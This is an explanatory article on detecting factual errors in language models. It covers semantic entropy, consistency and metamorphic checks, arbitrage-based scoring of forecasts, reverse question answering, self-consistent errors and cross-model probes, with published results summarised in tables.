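Short answers need a different comparison, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The spread over the groups is the semantic entropy:

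semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) × ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of an answer with meaning *c*, and the sum is over all meanings. Someone who can see only the model's text can estimate *p*(*c*) by the share of sampled answers with that meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that out of ten answers, six mean G12C, three mean G12D and one names some other protein. Then:

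semantic entropy = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.90

The numbers 0.511, 1.204 and 2.303 are the negative logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by the logarithm of the number of samples, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

| How the ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy | Divided by ln 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
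| 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| All different | 2.30 | 1 |

The score applies to the question as a whole, so if the user's original answer was G12C, a high score would flag a correct answer. If all ten answers agree on something false, the score is zero, so the method cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only errors that vary from one sample to the next.

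"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested its method on open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with ten sampled answers to each question about trivia, biology, arithmetic and other subjects. Semantic entropy, which is calculated from the meanings of the answers, reached an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording alone and 0.70 for P(True).

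Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one case, the model sometimes gave the launch date of a British television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put the two dates in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues combined repeated sampling with indirect questions. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim would answer, telling it to avoid yes-or-no questions and leave out the claim's specific facts. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and they calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

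### Results on current models

The scores from 2023 and 2024 do not carry over to newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested 13 methods on GPT-5.4 and three other models. For most tasks, they drew ten answers per question. The table shows the AUROC of three of the methods on GPT-5.4:

| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
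|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Long questions about company filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Reading handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was no better than guessing on four of the seven tasks because the sampled answers often fell into a single group, which makes the score zero. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the task.

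This does not prove that GPT-5.4 gives the same wrong answer every time. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped two answers together if their numbers were similar enough. They did not test whether the answers implied each other, so two summaries that differ in a single figure can easily end up in the same group. The graded method uses the same similarities without grouping the answers, and it scored 0.75 on the financial summaries, compared with 0.49 for semantic entropy. The answers must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping did not capture.

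The method in the last column measures how uncertain the model was about each token and how much its confidence varied between samples. It had the highest score of the three on six tasks, but it needs token probabilities, which a chat window does not show. It can also miss errors that a model makes with confidence. When all the answers to a question fell into one group, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, had a lower uncertainty score than the typical correct answer.

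These differences are uncertain, because each task had at most 200 questions and the one on company filings had only 30. No method was best on every task. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and reached a similar conclusion. How well a method worked depended on the task and the model. Access to a model's internal activity raised the best scores but did not guarantee a gain.

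Runs of false claims are also a problem for semantic entropy. In Chakrabarti's study of Qwen3 models, average semantic entropy was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first claim in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as common as first ones. A cut-off that flags the first claim may therefore miss many of the later ones.

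### The cost in extra calls

Asking "Are you sure?" requires one extra reply, while a consistency check requires several new answers and a comparison between them. The counts below are derived from the published procedures.

| Check | New answers | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect question about one title | 3 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy for one short answer | 10 | 9 to 45 |
| SelfCheckGPT for a passage of eight sentences | 20 passages | 160 |
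| Semantic entropy for a biography with seven claims | 126 | 126 to 252 |

Calculating semantic entropy requires comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group, so the number of pairs to compare varies and is highest when all the answers differ.

Agrawal and colleagues spent $412 on their experiments with the three OpenAI models, including the web searches, and called their method "impractically expensive". In *OpenHalDet*, collecting the extra evidence often took up most of a method's running time.

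There are several ways to reduce the computation needed. When Manakul and colleagues used four new passages instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Using a small classifier instead of ChatGPT to compare the passages lowered SelfCheckGPT's score for finding wrong sentences by less than a point. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method of estimating semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

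The samples can also come from several models. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) reports that a representative group of models detected errors better than repeated sampling from any single member, and at a lower cost. Different models are less likely to agree on a false answer than one model is to repeat one, although the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured limit the gain.

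A user can run the least demanding check in the table by hand, without any software, by asking the same open question in three new chats with any memory of past chats switched off. For a court case, the question could be which judge wrote the opinion. Before reading the replies, the user should decide how much disagreement will count as a warning.

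## How can checking that answers fit together expose an error?

A fact limits what else can be true, so a tester can ask the model different questions and check whether the answers are compatible. This can expose an error that repeating one question cannot, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose a model generates three answers in separate chats: a composer was born in 1840, her first opera opened in 1872, and she was 28 at the premiere. Someone born in 1840 would have been 31 or 32 in 1872, so at least one answer is wrong. A tester who has never heard of the composer can prove this by subtraction.

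The subtraction does not show which answer is wrong. Changing any one of the three could make them fit together: she could have been born in 1843 or 1844, the opera could have opened in 1868 or 1869, or she could have been 31 or 32. The subtraction also cannot prove that the answers are right. If the model had given her birth year as 1844, the answers would have fit together, but all three could still have been false.

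*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. If questions are related in a certain way, their true answers must be related in a matching way, even if nobody knows what those answers are. A set of answers that breaks this rule must therefore contain an error. Passing any number of these tests does not prove that the answers are correct, and it can be weak evidence, because many false statements produce no contradiction (*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI*, 2026).

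### Probabilities that do not add up

The same reasoning applies when a model answers with probabilities. Suppose it gives 0.7 to a claim and, in another chat, 0.5 to the claim's negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so the probabilities should total 1, but they total 1.2. A coherent assignment gives some probability *p* to the claim and 1 − *p* to its negation. Whatever *p* is:

|0.7 − *p*| + |0.5 − (1 − *p*)| ≥ |0.7 + 0.5 − 1| = 0.2

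Because the two gaps total at least 0.2, at least one of the model's figures must differ by 0.1 or more from its value in any coherent assignment. The smallest possible correction changes both figures by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4.

This proves less than the subtraction did. It shows that the model's probabilities are unreliable, but not that the claim is false. The claim may be true and 0.7 a sensible estimate, in which case only the 0.5 is wrong.

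### Families of rules

| Family | Example | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will women hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035? Will they hold half or fewer? | The probabilities total 1 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in two wordings | The answers are the same |
| Implication | Will the candidate win by at least 5%? By at least 1%? | The first probability is no higher than the second |
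| Arithmetic | Birth year, event year and age | Event year minus birth year equals the age, or the age plus one |
| Conditional probability | How likely is A? How likely is B if A happens? How likely are both? | The first two probabilities multiplied give the third |
| Reversal | Write a question that has this answer, then answer it | The original answer comes back |

Software engineers have used such rules since the 1990s in a method called metamorphic testing. For example, a tester who cannot check whether a program has squared a long number correctly can still check that it gives the same result for the negative of that number. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found 191 rules for language tasks in earlier research. Most require the answer to stay the same after a change that should not matter, such as replacing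 a word with a synonym or adding an irrelevant sentence.

A rule becomes a test once someone has questions that fit it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated this for questions about future events:

1. They collected questions from prediction markets and generated others from news articles.
2. A model wrote the related questions that each rule needed, such as the negation. For rules that combine two questions, a model first scored how relevant they were to each other, to avoid pairs such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
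3. A further model call rejected sets of questions that did not have the intended logical relation.
4. The model under test answered each question separately.
5. A formula measured how badly the answers broke the rule.

A tester can also start from established facts. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that uses logical rules to derive new statements from stored facts and their dates, then uses templates to turn those statements into questions. The tester then knows the right answers, but only for subjects the stored facts cover.

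### How to score a violation

The simplest score for the negation rule is the distance of the total from 1, which is 0.2 in the example above. A model that gives 0.5 and 0.6 gets the same score, 0.1, as one that gives 0.89 and 0.01. The second mistake may be far more serious, because 0.01 means near certainty that a statement is false.

Paleka and colleagues therefore measure arbitrage, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If the model gave a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, and treated these as fair prices for tickets that pay $1, a trader could sell it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so the trader would keep 20 cents whether or not the claim was true.

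With fixed prices, the trader could repeat this without limit. In the measure, each trade instead moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from *q* to *p* receives ln(*p*/*q*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss. Suppose the trader moves the claim from 0.7 to *p* and its negation from 0.5 to 1 − *p*. The total profit is then:

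- if the claim is true: ln(*p*/0.7) + ln(*p*/0.5) = ln(*p*² / 0.35)
- if the claim is false: ln((1 − *p*)/0.3) + ln((1 − *p*)/0.5) = ln((1 − *p*)² / 0.15)

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, and it is greatest when they are equal. That happens at *p* = 0.604, where the trader earns about 4.3 cents in either case. For any probability *a* of a claim and *b* of its negation, the formula is:

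violation = −2 ln( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) )

The answers 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a test. The answers 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057, more than five times as much. Every rule's score is in the same unit, so a tester can add up the scores for violations of different rules.

### Answers that people cannot check

Fluri and colleagues developed their framework for models whose answers people cannot grade, such as chess programs that play better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a chess position with no pawns and no castling does not affect the game, so the score should stay the same. The researchers tested this on 200,000 such positions with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The score changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of the positions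 and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many continuations made failures only three to seven times rarer.

They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 about future events, such as how many people will have climbed Everest by a given year. They scored inconsistencies between answers from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong violations.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
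|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals and records that can change in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, which links two conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a control test, the researchers repeated the question verbatim instead of paraphrasing it. Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

A model that has learned to follow one consistency rule may still break others. GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on the simple rules but hardly better on Bayes' rule. When Fluri and colleagues instructed it to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose to 17.3% and its violations of Bayes' rule rose to 68.6%.

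### Do inconsistent models make worse forecasts?

Unlike chess positions, forecasts eventually have a known outcome. Paleka and colleagues used questions about events after the models' training data ended, all settled by September 2024. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between forecasters' average violation, by the arbitrage measure, and their Brier score.

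| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| At least one of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on the conditional probability rule predicted accuracy well on both sets, but consistency on the negation rule predicted higher accuracy on one set and lower accuracy on the other. The figure of 0.92 is the highest for any of the ten rules, which were tested on a small group of forecasters, so it probably overstates the relationship. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. The models' error rates on MMLU, an exam unrelated to forecasting, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below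 the correlations for all ten rules together.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing inconsistencies would improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by replacing its answers with the coherent prices that the trader would choose. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on others, and they did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster can satisfy the negation and paraphrase rules perfectly by answering 0.5 to every question.

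Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a newer system in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it related questions separately, and its forecasts still broke the negation and implication rules. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same event improved the score by 6.6%, although many violations remained.

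The best method improved the score by 9.3% and reduced violations by 82% to 90%. It used a second model, trained to revise all the related forecasts together after reading the reasoning behind them. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. An inconsistency was therefore most useful as a reason to re-examine the evidence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several methods of training models to be more coherent. As developers adopt these methods, violations may decline more than errors do.

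### Violations and single answers

Those correlations compare whole models, but a user needs to know whether a violation makes a particular answer suspect. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on seven recent models, using invented situations whose correct probabilities can be calculated.

In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. The model estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate calls, it also estimates the chance that the newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The direct answer should equal the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is. With the correct figures:

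0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer and the calculated one differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven models nearly always passed simpler tests, such as whether the probabilities they gave an event and its opposite added up to 1. The GPT-5.1 forecaster's results were different, perhaps because it searched separately for each question, whereas Potash's prompts contained all the necessary information.

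For every model, larger gaps between the direct and calculated answers were associated with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap was large, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when the gap was very small. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

Potash found no general rule for which of the two answers to keep. When they differed widely, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Asking again in different words and averaging the replies would reduce GLM 5.3's inconsistencies, which came mostly from changes in wording. It would help less with Gemini's, which were just as large on average, because many of them persisted in every wording.

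### Turning the question round

In reverse question answering, a model is given an answer and must write a question that has only that correct answer. The model then answers its question without seeing the original answer. *Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models this way. Given the number 488, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. When given its own question, it correctly answered 77.

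The mismatch alone does not show where the error is, so the researchers checked the two steps separately. Nearly all results fell into four groups:

| | Answered its question correctly | Answered its question wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a suitable question | The original answer comes back | Only the answering failed |
| Wrote an unsuitable question | Only the question-writing failed | Both steps failed |

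When the answer was a number, most mismatches arose because the model wrote a question that didn't fit it. Given "127 countries", Claude 3 Opus asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council. It then correctly answered 188, which is the 193 members minus the five with a veto. It correctly answered a third of its own unsuitable questions, so missing knowledge does not fully explain its mistakes. When the answer was an obscure name or title, mismatches more often arose because the model answered the question incorrectly.

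Llama 3 70B wrote 379 duplicate questions for different numbers. A question with one correct answer can fit only one number, so a tester could have found many of these errors just by looking for repeats.

The results make reversal a poor test of whether a number is right, because all the numbers that Balepur and colleagues supplied were sound starting points and the mismatches arose afterwards. Some of the questions could not have led back to the original answer. In a sample of unsuitable questions that GPT-4 wrote for quantities and dates, nearly 60% had no definite answer, including one about attendance at an unnamed community festival.

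### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaQA, a test of factual answers. A model gives a short answer, then writes several restatements and several negations of it. In separate prompts, the model labels each one true, false or "not sure". A restatement labeled false or a negation labeled true scores 1, the opposite labels score 0, and "not sure" scores 0.5. MetaQA flags the answer if the average score is at least 0.5.

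Using both restatements and negations exposes a model that says "yes" to everything. With equal numbers of each, such a model scores 0.5 on every answer.

In one case, a model claimed that people use about 10% of their brains. It mostly repeated the claim when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT, the method based on repeated sampling, gave the claim a score of only 0.2. But the model judged reworded versions of the claim to be false, and MetaQA gave it a score of 0.75.

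The table compares the two methods on GPT-4o. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's figures for precision and the share of wrong answers.

| Questions | MetaQA: hit rate | MetaQA: false-alarm rate | SelfCheckGPT: hit rate | SelfCheckGPT: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46% | 4% | 22% | 3% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 58% | 7% | 47% | 8% |
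| FreshQA (up-to-date knowledge and false premises) | 47% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

MetaQA's likelihood ratios are about 13, 8 and 7, so a flag is strong evidence of an error. But it misses about half of the wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, an answer it does not flag still has an 11% chance of being wrong, compared with 18% before the test. The comparison may also be unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which depends on varied samples, because Yang and colleagues report setting all models to answer with little randomness. MetaQA did much worse with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. On HotpotQA, it flagged 73% of that model's wrong answers but also about 37% of its correct ones.

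Cho and colleagues ran a much larger study, with less encouraging results. They applied 36 rules to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and the open model Hermes 2, in about 561,000 tests. The rates below are calculated from their results, counting each rule violation as a sign that the model's first answer may be wrong.

| Task | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 13% | 12% |
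| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 21% | 18% |
| Rating how positive a text is | 28% | 27% |
| Naming the relation between two people or things | 34% | 31% |
| All tests together | 27% | 17% |

Within each task, a violation was almost as common after a correct first answer as after a wrong one. The overall likelihood ratio of about 1.6, calculated from the last row, is therefore misleading. It is higher mainly because the hardest task had both the most wrong answers and the most violations.

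MetaQA averages several judgments about one claim, whereas here a single violation counted as a flag. Many of the rules also involved damaging the text, for example by adding typos, and the model's second answer was often the wrong one.

### Why a violation can mislead

The harder the follow-up question, the less a violation reveals about the original answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and that every wrong answer breaks the rule. If the model also gets 30% of the follow-up questions wrong, independently of the first answers, it will break the rule on 270 of the 900 correct answers. Only 27% of the answers that break the rule are then wrong. If it gets 5% of the follow-up questions wrong, the figure is 69%. A follow-up should therefore be easier than the original question, but reverse questions about numbers are usually harder.

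A faulty test can flag a conflict when neither answer is wrong. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and found a real fault in 62%. The most common problem in the rest was a change to the question that altered its meaning too much or too little. One rule that introduces spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which made the question unclear. In MetaQA's brain example, one supposed negation stated that 90% of the brain goes unused, which repeats the original claim.

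Negation is difficult for the model under test as well. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that negated wording disrupts models' judgments of whether a statement is false and makes them more confident in their mistakes. If a model's answers break a negation rule, it may therefore only have misread "not".

The comparison can fail too. Cho and colleagues compared free-text answers using a small language model that measures similarity of meaning. It sometimes treated "unknown" and a paraphrase of it as different answers. When the question was how Charles II was related to Charles I, it also counted "son" and "successor" as a conflict, although both are correct.

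Repeating a failed test helps to identify a faulty comparison, but not a faulty question. When the researchers ran each failed test ten times, 46% of the violations caused by a badly altered question recurred every time. At most 11% of those caused by a faulty comparison did, because the model often worded its answer differently on the next attempt.

Rules about dates and quantities avoid most of these problems. The tester can ask for the birth year, the year of the premiere and the age at the premiere without paraphrasing or negating anything, and needs only subtraction to compare the answers.

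## Which errors pass every consistency check, and what catches them?

False answers can pass any consistency check if they fit together and the model gives them every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the simplest case, in which a model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning every time it is sampled. They call this a self-consistent error. To find such errors, they took a model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more answers at random. They classed a wrong first answer as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

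A model that fails in this way may still be able to give the right answer. If the right answer had a 5% chance of appearing in each draw, 15 draws would miss it 46% of the time. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose a wrong one-word answer has a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative has 20%. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and its chance of appearing 15 times in a row rises from 3.5% to 40%. Some of the self-consistent errors in the study would therefore probably vary at a higher temperature.

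The researchers counted both kinds of error on trivia and science questions, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes.

### How well detection methods find them

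Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 |
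| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three methods that need no training on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost directly from the definition. If all the samples have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score better than that. A correct answer that never varies ties with the error, which counts as half, and a correct answer that varies ranks below it. If *u* is the share of correct answers that never vary, then:

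AUROC on self-consistent errors = *u* / 2

This cannot exceed 0.5. Measured values for four models on two sets of questions ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The few above 0.5 may have occurred because the researchers estimated entropy from ten samples but used 15 to define the errors.

P(True) beat semantic entropy on self-consistent trivia errors for all four models, with scores of 0.68 to 0.75. The probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true can therefore carry some information when repeated sampling carries none. On the science questions, P(True) scored only 0.53 to 0.66.

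A method's overall score depends on the mix of errors. If a share *s* of all errors is self-consistent, then:

overall AUROC = *s* × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − *s*) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors)

With the figures in the table, semantic entropy scores 0.84 overall when 20% of the errors are self-consistent, but 0.68 when 60% are. A check that worked well on an older model can therefore do worse on a newer one because the newer model no longer makes the errors that are easy to catch. This may partly explain why semantic entropy did so poorly on GPT-5.4 in the tests by Pawar and colleagues, although their way of grouping answers also contributed.

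### Why a model repeats a false answer

The causes of self-consistent errors are not known, but Tan and colleagues conjecture that they come from common misconceptions in the training data and from biases that models pick up during supervised fine-tuning. If most of the text about a subject repeats a myth, a model could learn the myth as firmly as it learns a fact. Another kind of check may still catch the error. In the MetaQA example, the model kept repeating that people use 10% of their brains but rejected reworded versions of the claim.

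A language model can be confidently wrong even when it knows the answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model answered correctly every time in a plain format. They then put a harmless introduction before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and some of the answers became wrong. They measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was at least as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion.

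A request for accuracy can have the same effect. In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When the prompt also asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses, the model named the Arctic fox. About 4% to 14% of consistently correct answers became wrong in this way, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt.

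A user could expose such an error by asking the plain question in a new chat, where the model answers it correctly. This does not work for what Simhi and colleagues call an uninformed guess, where the model is certain of a wrong answer and has not learned the right one that would contradict it.

Reasoning before answering also makes a model's errors more alike, as Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Two Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. For problems with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random were the same:

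chance of a match = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to a problem, and *n*ₐ is the number of times a particular wrong answer *a* appears. If six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those are 12 and two are 15, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47%.

Reasoning raised this chance for both models on all five sets of problems. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 38% to 51% on competition mathematics and from 65% to 77% on graduate-level science questions. The chance still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, which suggests that the increase did not come just from reasoning solving the easier problems and leaving a different set of errors behind.

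Reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. A user is therefore better off with reasoning on, although a consistency check will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The problems were mathematical or multiple-choice, so the effect on recalled facts could be different.

Drawing more samples doesn't reveal these errors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied why so many samples agree when the most common answer is wrong. They simulated independent draws from the model's usual mix of answers to each question. For five open models, this reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Much of the agreement therefore comes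 from a stable preference for one wrong answer. If a model gives that answer 70% of the time, a larger sample will estimate the rate more precisely without showing that the answer is wrong.

### Why coherence does not single out the truth

A more ambitious idea is to look for truth inside the model by its logical structure, such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this rule in a method called contrast-consistent search:

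1. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each text.
3. They trained a probe to convert this activity into two probabilities, *p*⁺ for the "yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "no" text.

The probe never saw a correct answer during training. It only had to minimise this quantity for each question:

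loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from making the first term zero by outputting 0.5 every time.

The probe was right 71% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the models' own answers. When the researchers added misleading context by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's accuracy fell from 80% to 71%, while the probe's stayed above 80%.

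Burns and colleagues assumed that few things other than truth would satisfy the rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. For example, *h* could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. If *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. A probe that detects only whether the number of letters is even therefore gets a perfect score.

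The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will produce them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method learned in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt containing a film review, which the probes were supposed to classify as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted her opinion.

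Coherence can still work very well when truth is the most prominent pattern. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole collection of claims as true or false without any correct answers. An algorithm searched for the labels with the highest score:

score = *α* × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

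On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fine-tuning a model on the labels it found easiest to predict worked as well as fine-tuning it on the correct ones. But the method did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect the sun with the quality of a poem, so its labels followed some other standard.

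In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind on harder data. One set contained political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining methods helped only partly.

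More consistent models may not be safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a medical case study in which models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for benchmark scores. This correlation does not show that consistency caused the mistakes.

### Reading the answer with a second model

A check can catch a self-consistent error only if it uses information beyond the model's own answers. A second model may provide that information. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

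This is compatible with the much higher overlap that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the much larger Llama model answered correctly.

The low overlap led Tan and colleagues to develop a cross-model probe. It works like this:

1. The first model answers a question.
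2. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the answer but does not write anything.
3. One probe reads the first model's internal activity, and another reads the verifier's. The researchers have trained both on answers labelled right or wrong.
4. A formula combines the two scores.

combined score = (1 − *λ*) × (score from the first model) + *λ* × (score from the verifier)

The researchers chose the weight *λ* using a separate set of questions. When they trained the probes on one subject and tested them on the other, adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.05 to 0.10. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, it rose from 0.74 to 0.80. Training and testing on the same subject gave gains of 0.01 to 0.08.

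A comparison of four verifiers suggests where the gain comes from. The first model was Qwen2.5-7B, and its own probe scored 0.825 on the science questions.

| Verifier | Same family as the first model? | Combined AUROC | Weight on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
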